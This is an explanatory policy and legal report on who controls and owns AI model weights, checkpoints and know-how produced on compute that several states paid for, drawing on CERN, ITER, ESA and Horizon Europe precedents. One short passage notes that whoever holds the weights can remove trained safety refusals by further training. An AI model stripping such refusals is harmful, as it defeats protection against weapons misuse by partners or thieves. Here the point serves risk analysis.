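# Control of Model Weights and Intellectual Property from Jointly Funded Compute

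## What is there to control in a jointly trained model?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a cluster of specialised chips adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text, images or sound well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Usually a single company pays for the chips, stores the weights and decides who may use the model. When several states pay for the cluster, one party may own the model, another may store it, and another may decide who can use it, who can change it and whether to release it to the public. The states that paid may end up with none of these roles.

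The question is practical in late 2026 because Europe is founding joint projects faster than it is settling their terms. In July, the European Union opened a call for seven large AI training sites (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September, nineteen member states launched a joint industrial AI project worth over ten billion euros (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). In December, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026) announced a seven-state laboratory that will use its members' public computers. Much of the motive is fear of dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bridge powers" for countries that have real AI talent and resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. These countries mostly use foreign models over the internet, and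 that access can be withdrawn. A US order of 12 June 2026 led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), and the company began restoring them only on 1 July.

### What a training run leaves behind

A training run produces much more than the final weights. The fullest public inventories come from projects that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The release included the final weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the training data, the code for training and data preparation, the evaluation tools and the logs.

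A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Engineers save checkpoints in case the machine crashes and because training runs in stages. A long general stage, pretraining, produces a "base" model. Shorter post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason step by step or refuse dangerous requests. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists published checkpoints from six stages of training.

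For control, the checkpoints may matter as much as the final file, because each is a starting point for other models. Ettinger and colleagues built three different lines of model from one base. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss Apertus project, a collaboration of public institutions, made its second generation of models by resuming training from the first. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, was trained on 2 trillion further tokens (small fragments of text, image or sound) on top of the original 15 trillion. Anyone with the old checkpoint, the chips and a recipe could also have skipped the original training. So if an agreement among states defines "the model" as only the final file, it leaves out the checkpoints, which a departing partner would very much want to take.

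Code and recipes are separate assets from the weights, and owners treat them separately. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model designs, the researchers had clearance to release the weights of 16 models of one design. For 48 training runs of another design, they published the recipes and evaluation results but not the weights, so anyone who wants those models has to pay to train them again.

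Data is messier because much of it belongs to someone else before the project begins. Research agreements commonly distinguish background, the intellectual property that partners bring with them, from results, which the project creates. Modern models rely on a lot of background. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the models and datasets upstream of one Olmo 3 model and found 409, counting only those that could be recovered from public documentation. Even if four governments agreed on how to divide the results, an outsider's licence could still limit what they may do with them.

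Joint training also produces know-how, most of which is not stored on any disk. The Apertus team's account illustrates how much a large run requires. Engineers at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, profiled the runs across the whole system and tuned its network, storage and memory. The longest stage of the 70-billion-parameter run broke into 65 segments as scheduling windows closed and jobs failed. Start-ups, saving and stalls cut that model's effective training speed by roughly 30 per cent. Receiving every file from such a run does not give a partner the ability to repeat it, which stays largely with the people who ran the machine. Developers guard this kind of asset, since frontier laboratories, as Abecassis and colleagues note, rely on trade secrets more than on patents.

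### Why a weights file is unlike a telescope

States have long shared expensive scientific machines such as telescopes. Only one partner can use a telescope on a given night, so the partners can divide the nights in proportion to what each paid, and a partner who leaves stops getting them. A computing cluster can be shared in much the same way, because chip-hours are also scarce and divisible. The weights trained on it are different, because one partner can use a copy without preventing the others from using theirs.

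Model weights can be copied exactly at almost no cost. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The copy performs just as well as the original, and because the original stays in place, a theft may go unnoticed.

Any number of holders can run their copies of the model at once, so partners do not have to take turns, but they also lose the obvious way of sharing in proportion to what each paid. A tenth of a model is of no use, so a state that paid a tenth of the cost either gets the whole file, and has the same model as the state that paid the most, or does not get it at all. Partners can still divide votes, revenue and time on the machines that run the model.

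Altering a model costs far less than making one. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and the two short stages after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. They put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the nine days of post-training would cost about $440,000 even if it used the entire cluster, and that includes repeated attempts at each stage by a team trying to build a good assistant.

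Removing behaviour usually takes much less. Xu and colleagues assume that anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals by further training, and before release they tested versions of their own models with the refusals already removed. If the partners in a joint project train their model to refuse help with weapons design, the refusal offers some protection against users who reach the model only through a service, but very little against a partner or thief who has the weights.

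Finally, nobody can recall a copy of the weights. The Apertus team asks downloaders to accept a use policy and has a channel for sending them updates, but a downloader who ignores an update still has a working model. A court can order a defendant in its jurisdiction to delete the weights, but it would have a hard time establishing that no copies remained. Likewise, expelling a partner state that already holds the weights ends only its claim on the next model, whereas a state expelled from a shared telescope can no longer observe with it.

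### Four states and seven powers

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the cost of a cluster. The cluster is in A, the host state, and a company registered in A operates it. The partners train a model on the cluster.

"Control" of this model covers at least seven separate powers, which need not all go to the same party. Here is one arrangement the four parties might sign.

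| Power | What the holder can do | Holder in this arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Assert whatever rights the law gives in the model, and sue over misuse | A joint body of the four states |
| Custody | Keep the files, and keep other people away from them | The operating company |
| Use | Run the model on its own tasks | Public agencies in all four states |
| Modification | Train the model further or change its behaviour | A laboratory in B |
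| Sub-licensing | Pass permission to use the model on to third parties | A licensing office in C |
| Release | Publish the weights for anyone to download | The four states, by unanimous vote |
| Cutting off | End somebody else's use | The operating company, on the joint body's instructions |

D's formal terms are fairly good. For a tenth of the cost, it has a seat on the body that owns the model, the right to use the model, and a veto over its release, but it has never held the file containing the weights.

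The table mixes permissions with abilities. Ownership and sub-licensing are permissions created by law or contract, and the partners can assign them fairly freely. Custody depends on where the disks are and who has the passwords, and it gives the custodian other abilities regardless of the contract. The operating company has no right to modify or publish the model, yet its engineers could do either in an afternoon. C's licensing office can sign up a customer but cannot deliver anything unless the company cooperates. B's laboratory can retrain the model only by sending jobs to machines in A.

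The power to cut others off is the most unevenly distributed of the seven. The company can do it, and so in practice can anyone who can give the company orders. That plausibly includes the government of A, though the row lists it only as one of four parties with a say. B, C and D together pay 60 per cent of the bill but have no equivalent power.

The contract still has value, because the company has assets and a reputation to lose and A will presumably want its partners' money for the next cluster. But a contract mostly works after a breach, through damages or the threat of them. Damages are a reasonable remedy for a few weeks of lost service but a poor one for a leaked file.

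Releasing the weights destroys most of the other forms of control. Once the weights are public, C's licences are hard to sell and nobody can cut off anyone else's access. Release can also be partial. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open weights, where a developer publishes the learned numbers, from full open source, which includes the code, the training data and the rest of the production process. The four states could publish the final weights and keep the base model, the data and the recipes private, or do the reverse.

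### Hosted access and holding a copy

D can use the joint model in two ways. Under hosted access, its agencies send requests over a network to the machines in A, where the operator runs the model and returns the answers. Alternatively, D receives a copy of the weights and runs the model on machines it chooses.

Hosted access has advantages, some of them for D. The operator can fix a fault for everyone at once, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. If C's agencies start using the model in a way that alarms D, the operator could stop them. The drawback is that D's requests, which may contain tax records or military plans, pass through machines under A's law, and the operator or A can end the service. If D has its own copy, its requests stay within its borders and nobody can end its use of the model by closing an account. But nobody else can repair that copy,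 notice that someone has stolen it, or restrain a future government of D from misusing it.

A copy of the model's weights gives its holder independence only if the holder also has the chips to run it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and inference, the running of a trained model, to printing copies, because the cost of training is fixed while the cost of inference grows with use. A state that wants its hospitals, schools and firms to use the joint model therefore needs computing capacity in proportion to its own demand, in addition to its share of the training cluster.

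Even a single user also needs a minimum number of chips, because the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. A common data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes, so the smallest comfortable machine needs at least two, and in practice more, unless the holder compresses the weights, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Any government can afford two chips, but some may not be able to afford the thousands that national use would require. The supply is also very uneven. The OECD essay put American firms' share of the world's AI computing power at nearly three-quarters in late 2025, and Europe's at 5 per cent.

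If D has no large data centre of its own, it will probably rent one. If it rents in A, the file it runs is stored in A again, and D has something close to hosted access. If it rents from a foreign cloud company, a fifth government gains power over the machines. D would still be better placed than under hosted access alone if it kept another copy at home, because after a cut-off it would need new chips but not a new model.

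## Can model weights be owned in law?

In the arrangement between states A, B, C and D, a joint body owns the model. That body can own the disks that store the weights as ordinary property, but this gives it no claim on someone else's copy of the weights. For that it needs intellectual property, which the law grants mainly over original works, some databases, inventions and secrets. Weights qualify fairly well as secrets but fit the other categories poorly.

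### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression, and in most countries that expression must come from a person. The leading American case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his own machine listed as its only author, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him. The judges concluded that an author must be human because other parts of the Copyright Act tie the length of protection to the author's life and set rules for the author's heirs. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

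Thaler had named no human author, so the case did not decide how much human involvement is enough. In a training run, engineers choose the model's design, the mix of data and the training schedule, but nobody chooses any of the 70 billion resulting weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to national laws written by practising lawyers, therefore considers weights unlikely to be copyrightable in the United States. It is less definite about EU law, where it says the answer depends on whether the weights reflect human creative choices.

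In *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Wolters Kluwer, January 2024), Nuno Sousa e Silva says it is debatable whether high-level control of training could make someone the author of the weights. He thinks their technical function is a bigger obstacle to copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original, and he argues that a weight can only be expressed as the number it is. This argument seems weaker than the one about authorship. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with quite different weights and much the same abilities, so function does not dictate the numbers. But no person picked one set over the other, so the problem of authorship remains.

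An unusual rule in British law might help. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts 50 years. A consortium would have to establish whether that was the company that ran the machines, the laboratory that planned the run, or the four states that paid. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the modern test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, because a computer-generated work by definition has no human author. The British government has consulted on abolishing the rule. A consortium that relied on it would therefore have a doubtful right, and only in the UK.

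Copyright still protects the training code, as it does other software, because people write it. But a thief who takes only the weights can load them with newly written code, so this copyright is not much of an obstacle.

### Database right and patents

A 1996 EU directive created a separate right for databases. The right requires no creativity, only a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. Weights take a large investment to produce, and Sousa e Silva makes the most careful case that the right covers them.

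First, a weights file must count as a database, which is a collection of independent items, methodically arranged and individually accessible. Software can find any single weight, but a single weight means nothing to a human reader. Sousa e Silva relies on a case about topographical maps, in which the Court of Justice read "database" broadly and considered the value of the extracted material to anyone interested in it. On that reading, a weights file could just about qualify.

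The second hurdle is harder to clear. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, a dispute over lists of runners, the Court of Justice held that the relevant investment is in seeking out and collecting existing material. Money spent on creating the material does not count, and training looks very much like creation. Sousa e Silva replies that weights represent information already present in the training data, or that as mere numbers they existed beforehand. The first reply has some merit. The second would apply equally to any list of new figures, so accepting it would leave little of the court's distinction.

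Even if he is correct, only makers based in the EU can hold the database right. The directive's preamble describes the maker as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing. In a joint project, that could be the states themselves, some of which may be outside the EU. Under a 2019 directive on open data, public bodies, unlike companies, may not use the database right to prevent the reuse of documents that the directive covers. The United States has no equivalent right.

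Patents protect inventions, and a list of numbers, such as a model's weights, is not an invention. European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, and *Generative AI*, a note from the Spanish law firm Garrigues, calls it practically impossible to patent a bare model. American law is much the same, since the court in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* held that a mere collection of data falls outside the categories a patent can cover.

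A consortium could patent a new training technique, or a medical device in which the model does a specific technical job. In Europe, a patent on a process also covers what the process directly produces, so a patent on a training method could conceivably cover the weights, though this appears to be untested. The patent office would publish the method, and the patent would not stop a rival from training a model some other way.

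### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law does not ask who created the information or whether it is original. Under Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, information qualifies if it passes three tests:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
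3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses almost the same words. An unpublished weights file on a guarded server meets all three requirements, as do checkpoints, training recipes and records of failed runs. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the UN's intellectual property agency, gives weights as an example of a trade secret a developer can protect, particularly if outsiders see only the model's output. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, considers trade secrecy the most coherent of the available tools.

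The protection has limits that matter for a joint project. It covers improper acquisition, use and disclosure, but not independent discovery, so anyone may train a similar model from scratch. Under the directive, anyone may also study a product that is on the market, unless a contract forbids it. That could include distillation, in which someone sends a hosted model many questions and trains a copy on its answers. Developers' terms of service commonly prohibit distillation for this reason.

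Contracts can settle questions that trade secret law does not readily resolve, such as which ministry may run the model, who may retrain it and what a departing partner must delete. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes contract drafting as the last real line of defence. But a contract binds only those who sign it. Trade secret law allows a claim against a stranger who bought the file from a disloyal engineer, provided that the stranger knew or should have known where it came from.

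It is also unclear who could bring that claim. The directive gives its remedies to the "trade secret holder", defined as a person lawfully controlling the secret. In the example, that is most obviously the operating company in A. The joint body can argue that it controls the file through its instructions to the company. D, which has never had the file, would struggle to show control. American federal law instead gives the claim to whoever has title to the secret or a licence in it, which would help D. A short clause in the agreement making every partner a holder, with a right to sue, would help a good deal, although a court might still look at who actually controls the file.

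Four states or nineteen can share a trade secret without destroying it, as long as each has a duty of confidence. But each additional holder must also take reasonable steps to protect it. If B stores its copy on a badly protected university server and someone takes it, the thief's customers will argue that the partners did not guard their secret. Freedom-of-information laws, which the directive leaves in place, may also oblige public bodies to disclose what they hold. Most of these laws contain exemptions for commercial secrets and national security, but the exemptions differ, and the officials who apply them answer to their own state.

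Suppose D obtains the file and publishes it against the others' wishes. A, B and C may have a claim against D for breach of contract, if they can find a court willing to hear a claim against a state. They soon have very little legal recourse against anyone else. ACC Docket's *IP Challenges in the Data-fueled AI World* notes that protection ends once a secret is publicly available. Someone who downloads the file on the first day, knowing that D had no right to publish it, may still be liable. Once the file is generally available, the directive lets a defendant who was not responsible for the leak ask the court to lift an injunction. One partner can therefore end the legal protection of all four, even through carelessness, whatever share of the cost it paid.

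Deliberately releasing model weights to the public has the same effect on secrecy. A use policy like the one for Apertus then depends mainly on the downloader's agreement, and someone who gets the weights from a friend hasn't agreed to the policy.

### Joint owners who never agreed on terms

The partners will also own rights whose legal status is clear, such as copyright in the code and patents on training techniques. If they own such a right jointly and their contract does not cover a question, national law supplies a default. For patents, these defaults differ widely between countries.

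| If one co-owner of a patent wants to ... | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the invention itself | Free to do so, and owes the others nothing | Free to do so, and owes the others nothing | Free to do so, but must compensate co-owners who do not use it |
| Grant a non-exclusive licence | May do so alone | Needs everyone's consent | May do so alone, after notice and with compensation |
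| Sue an infringer | Normally needs all the owners to join | May sue alone, but must make the others parties | May sue alone, after notifying the others |
| Sell its share | May do so alone | Needs everyone's consent | May do so, but the others can buy it first |

Suppose engineers from all four states invent a faster way of training, the partners patent it in the United States, Britain and France, and their agreement does not mention patents. D, which paid 10 per cent, wants to license the method to a chip company. In the United States, D can do so without the others' consent and keep the fee. In Britain, any of the other three can veto the deal. In France, D can go ahead if it notifies the others and pays them fair compensation, although they may choose to buy D out instead.

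If a competitor then copies the method, any of the four can sue in Britain and France. In an American court, D can usually stop the case by refusing to join it, and the competitor might well offer D something in return for refusing. The competitor could instead buy a licence from D. Under all these rules on licensing and suing, A has no greater say than D, even though A paid 40 per cent of the cost.

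The defaults for copyright are different again. An American co-owner of the training code can license it non-exclusively without the other owners' consent but has to share the profits with them. In Britain all the co-owners have to consent to a licence, and in Germany joint authors generally have to agree before anyone exploits the work, though none may refuse in bad faith. Two courts could also name different owners of the same code, because courts differ on which country's law decides ownership. Under an influential American appeals ruling of 1998, it is the law of the country with the closest connection to the work, usually where it originated, while many European courts apply the law of the country where the claimant seeks protection.

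There are fewer default rules for the weights themselves when they are held as a shared secret. The EU directive has no rules on how joint holders should deal with each other. In *Murray v Yorkshire Fund Managers* (1998), an English case, a group of people prepared a plan to buy a business and then dropped one member. The Court of Appeal held that he could not stop the others from using the plan, because his right to object had depended on a relationship that was now over. A consortium is very different from a failed business deal, but a court might treat a state expelled from one the same way. Existing multinational research bodies avoid much of this uncertainty by writing their own rules on ownership and access.

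### Other people's works inside the file

A weights file may infringe someone else's copyright even if its makers hold no copyright in it. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data closely enough to reproduce them, so whoever stores such a model may be storing a copy of that data. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

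The Munich case concerned nine German song lyrics. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Its lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it returned much of the text. They had switched off web search in the customised versions they used, so the words came from the model. According to the headnotes of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a memorised text counts as a reproduction even if it is spread across the parameters and cannot be located as a separate record. A translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models". EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the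 court held that this exception covers assembling the training data and not the copy that ends up in the model.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, so Getty dropped its claim about copying during training. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

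The two judgments conflict less than the headlines suggest. Getty argued that a model made by copying was itself an infringing copy. It never claimed that the model stored copies of its pictures, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. GEMA did claim storage, and had chat records to prove it. An English court with the same evidence about lyrics might agree with the Munich court, although Smith's description of what weights are would make that harder.

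Scholars also disagree about whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work, and that such a model is itself a copy for copyright purposes. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich ruling, objects that the file is a compressed statistical representation, and that nobody can open it and read a song. Förster (2026) notes a similar split among German academics. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to be practical and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they call that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Stability AI, but the prediction looks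 sensible and would also roughly reconcile the two judgments. Under that approach, oddly, one file can be a copy of nine songs but of none of the millions of other works used to train it.

These rulings are provisional. OpenAI's case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the same lower-court chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator, over six compositions. Conventus Law reports that the judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail and keeps what a listener would notice. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works. They left open whether weights are copies under American law. Suno can appeal. The English Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright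 questions*.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google, included questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the court that those questions are hypothetical and inadmissible, though it also offers views on them, some provisional. If the judges follow that advice, they will decide the case without ruling on training.

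### One file in two countries

Suppose A is Germany, B is the United Kingdom, and the operating company keeps identical copies of the joint model in Munich and London. The model outputs the lyrics of a copyrighted song whenever a user asks for them.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, storing the copy in Germany is enough to infringe. OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, and the defendants must disclose their revenue and pay damages. The order treats copying within the model and copying in the chatbot's answers as separate infringements. A filter that stops the chatbot from reproducing the song would therefore address only the copying in its answers, though it would also make memorisation harder to prove. To address the copying within the model, the company could buy a licence, retrain the model until the song is gone, or move the file out of Germany.

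Under the London court's reasoning, the other copy is probably lawful for now. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation, so sending the copy there counts as importing it. But importing is unlawful only if the file is an infringing copy and the importer knows or has reason to believe so. An operator that has just lost a case in Munich over the same file would find it hard to deny knowledge. Its defence would depend on whether the file is an infringing copy, which is the issue in Getty's appeal.

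So the partners have a legal reason to keep the weights in B, even if they chose A for its electricity. Moving the file would not remove every risk. In the Suno case, the Munich court also ruled on training done in the United States, using a venue rule for collecting societies that applies once at least one infringement has taken place in Germany. It also held that offering the model to users in Germany infringes copyright. A joint model hosted in London and used by German agencies might therefore still create liability under German law, though officials are less obviously a "public" than the users of a service open to anyone who registers.

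In this example, receiving its own copy also turns D from a customer into a possible infringer under its own law, because of training data that A's engineers may have chosen. An agreement that distributes copies of the weights needs to specify who pays if a court finds that they contain a copyrighted song.

### Should weights be property?

Some lawyers favour a firmer right. Sousa e Silva argues that protection would give developers more control over copies and retrained versions, and would let those who publish weights enforce their licence conditions against people who never agreed to them. A property right would make the most difference after a leak. Trade secret protection ends when the file becomes public, but with a property right the owners could still act against a company that downloaded the weights and built a business on them. This would be some help to a consortium worried about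 one careless partner, though only against users whom a court can find and who care about the law.

It is hard to argue that companies need a new exclusive right in model weights to make them invest, because they have already spent enormous sums on training with little more than secrecy and contracts to protect the result. The European Commission reviewed the EU's database right in 2005 and 2018 and found no good evidence that it had increased investment in databases. A right in weights could also be unfair to authors. Developers who defend their use of other people's works say that training only extracts patterns, which nobody owns. If they then claimed to own the resulting patterns, authors could reasonably ask why the argument applies only to authors' works. In the Suno case, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the presiding judge said it could not be right for copyright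 to disappear between the training and a recognisable output.

Whether a consortium of states would want a property right in model weights might depend on its plans. The right would give it legal protection if it tried to keep its model secret and failed. But if it intends to retrain models that others have published, as many public projects do, the same right would give the original developers a new claim over its work.

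## Who owns the results in existing multinational research bodies?

States that pay for research together usually agree in advance who will own the results, so national default rules seldom matter. A consortium can look to four obvious precedents. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, are building in southern France. The European Space Agency (ESA) spends its members' money on satellites and rockets, mostly bought from industry. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, gives grants to groups of universities, institutes and companies.

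### CERN publishes its science and licenses its technology

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) covers results in a single sentence, under which CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. The Convention has no article on intellectual property. The sentence on results was presumably written for measurements of particles, which nobody can own and which other physicists need to see to check.

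CERN also produces magnets, detectors, electronics and software, and it treats these more like an ordinary owner would. According to training slides from CERN (2018), intellectual property that a contractor creates under a CERN contract belongs to CERN, which may license it back to the contractor. In research collaborations where someone else owns the results, CERN's policy is to require a free, irrevocable and perpetual licence to use them for its scientific programme. IP-Watch's *European Nuclear Lab CERN Launches New Easy IP Plan* (2012) describes a scheme that let businesses take an exclusive or non-exclusive licence to a CERN-owned idea without paying royalties. CERN kept the patent, had a say in what the technology was used for, and gave no guarantees.

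A duty to publish is compatible with patents, which are public anyway, but conflicts with keeping model weights secret. If a model trained at a CERN-like laboratory counted as a result of experimental work, the treaty would apparently require an open-weight release, but if it counted as technology, the laboratory could keep the weights and license them. The Convention's wording leaves the classification unclear, though CERN's record with software suggests release. CERN put the code of the World Wide Web into the public domain in 1993. Its *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) aims to maximise the effect of the laboratory's technology on society and draws on a task force's advice about open-source licensing.

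CERN's member states have no special claim on its technology. Each has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays, and the Convention does not entitle any of them to a licence. If money is left over when a programme ends, the participating states divide it in proportion to their contributions, but the Convention has no such formula for dividing knowledge. CERN hardly needs one, because it publishes its results.

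The ban on military work applies only to CERN's own activities and does not stop an army from using what CERN has published. CERN could, however, refuse to license its technology to a weapons maker.

### ITER members owe each other licences, but mainly for fusion

ITER's partners hope to compete one day in selling fusion power, and their rules are much more detailed. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has an annex on information and intellectual property. According to ITER, its Council has since adopted further rules for applying the annex.

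In the ITER reactor project, whoever creates intellectual property owns it. The members contribute mostly by having their own companies build parts of the reactor, and a member or its company owns the intellectual property from that work. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, owns what its staff create, including staff on loan from the members. If several parties create something together and nobody can separate their contributions, they own it jointly and have to agree on terms.

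The owner of this "generated" intellectual property then owes the other members licences, which depend on what they want it for:

- For publicly funded fusion research, the owner must give every other member a free, irrevocable, non-exclusive licence. Members can pass these rights on within their own territory.
- For commercial fusion, the owner must offer a non-exclusive licence on terms at least as good as it gives to anyone else. It cannot refuse a member that accepts those terms.
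- For uses outside fusion, the annex merely encourages the owner to make commercial deals.

Licences to companies from non-member countries follow rules that the Council must adopt unanimously.

Each party keeps the background it brought. If the reactor needs non-confidential background, such as a patented method, the other members again get a free licence for public fusion research. If the background is a trade secret, the ITER Organization may use it free of charge to build, run and repair the reactor. The other members get only a promise of "best efforts" to sell them a licence, or finished items that contain the secret, for their own public research programmes. An owner that offers terms as good as its other customers get cannot then refuse to sell.

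These rights do not vary with what a member pays. Europe bears a little under half of the construction cost and each of the other six members about 9 per cent, but all seven get the same licences. In the Council, however, votes are weighted by contribution on matters that do not need unanimity.

The military rule is stricter than CERN's because it binds the members as well as the organisation. Members may use technology they generate or receive under the agreement only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone else for non-peaceful ones. The agreement also does not require a member to transfer technology against its own export control laws, so a government can promise a licence and later lawfully withhold the technology. If other members object, the agreement provides for consultation and mediation, with arbitration only if the parties to the dispute agree.

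Any party except Euratom, the host, can give notice to leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years. A party that leaves still owes its contribution to construction, and licences already granted continue.

### ESA leaves ownership with the contractor

ESA's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1975), requires the agency to secure suitable rights in inventions for itself and each programme's participating states, but not to own the inventions. Under ESA's *Rules on Information, Data and Intellectual Property* (2014), the contractor that develops something owns it, on the theory that the originator is best placed to exploit it.

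When ESA has paid the whole cost, it and the participating states can use the results free of charge for ESA's own programmes. A participating state that wants them for its own public needs in space pays less than the market price. For any other purpose it pays the market price, and the contractor may refuse if it can show that this would harm its legitimate commercial interests. Universities and research institutes in all the member states can use the results free of charge for their own science, but the contractor may refuse them on the same ground.

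A contractor that has shared the cost keeps more rights to the results. ESA can still use them free of charge for its own programmes, but the price participating states pay depends on how much the contractor contributed. All other use is charged at market price.

Other clauses keep ESA from depending entirely on the owner. The agency can have a second company remake a product for ESA's programmes, and the original contractor must then supply the necessary documents, technical help and know-how. A contractor that patents an invention but doesn't use it may have to license it to someone else at a reduced price. ESA can see source code only in special cases and under confidentiality. But it may insist on owning the rights to software that controls missions from the ground if it expects to need the software for more than five years. The contractor then gets a free licence. ESA's Council can also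 decide that the agency will own other results, which member states can then use free for any purpose, including outside space.

The Convention also lets any state that helped fund a programme request the resulting products for its own purposes. The state must pay for them, but it can ask ESA whether the contractor's price is fair.

ESA works for "exclusively peaceful purposes". Many governments read "peaceful" in space law as "non-aggressive", which allows satellites that armed forces also use. The agency's power over exports depends on who owns the technology. According to ESA, its transfer board can veto transfers of technology the agency owns outside the member states. If a contractor owns the technology, the board can only send a recommendation to the national authority that issues export licences. By leaving ownership with industry, the member states have also left most export decisions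 to the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

### Horizon Europe gives rights to participants

Horizon Europe works through grant agreements with "beneficiaries", the organisations that carry out the research. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), each beneficiary owns the results it generates. Beneficiaries own a result jointly if they produced it together and cannot separate their contributions. Unless they agree otherwise, each joint owner may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders if it gives the others advance notice and fair compensation.

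Partners in a project have access rights to each other's results. Access is free if a partner needs a result to do its own part of the project. If it needs the result to exploit its own results afterwards, it gets access on "fair and reasonable conditions", which may include a fee. The same rights extend to background, except that partners must declare any restrictions before they sign and may agree to charge for it. A partner with access can sub-license only if the owner agrees. A partner that wants access for exploitation must normally ask within a year of the project's end. A partner that leaves must still give the others access. If a partner defaults on its obligations, the beneficiaries may agree to end its access.

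Governments get few rights to the results, even though their taxpayers fund the programme. EU institutions can use the results free of charge for non-commercial policy work. National authorities have a similar right only for research on civil security, such as policing and disaster response, and only under an agreement that sets the conditions.

The grant agreement may also let the funder object when a beneficiary that received EU money wants to transfer ownership, or grant an exclusive licence, to an organisation in a country that is neither in the EU nor associated with the programme. The funder can object only if the deal is also out of line with EU interests. For European Research Council (ERC) grants, the ERC's executive agency has 60 days to assess a proposed deal, according to the ERC's *Managing Intellectual Property*. The duty to notify the funder of such deals lasts until four years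 after the project ends.

Horizon Europe funds only research focused exclusively on civil applications, with one recent exception. A December 2025 amendment allows the Accelerator, a fund for start-ups and other small companies, to support products with both civil and military uses and to invest in some defence technology. Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* (2026) reports that a dedicated €100 million defence scheme opened in June. The Accelerator supports single companies, so the exception would not help a consortium. The civilian rule governs what the grant pays for, and the regulation contains no general ban on the owner later selling the result to an army.

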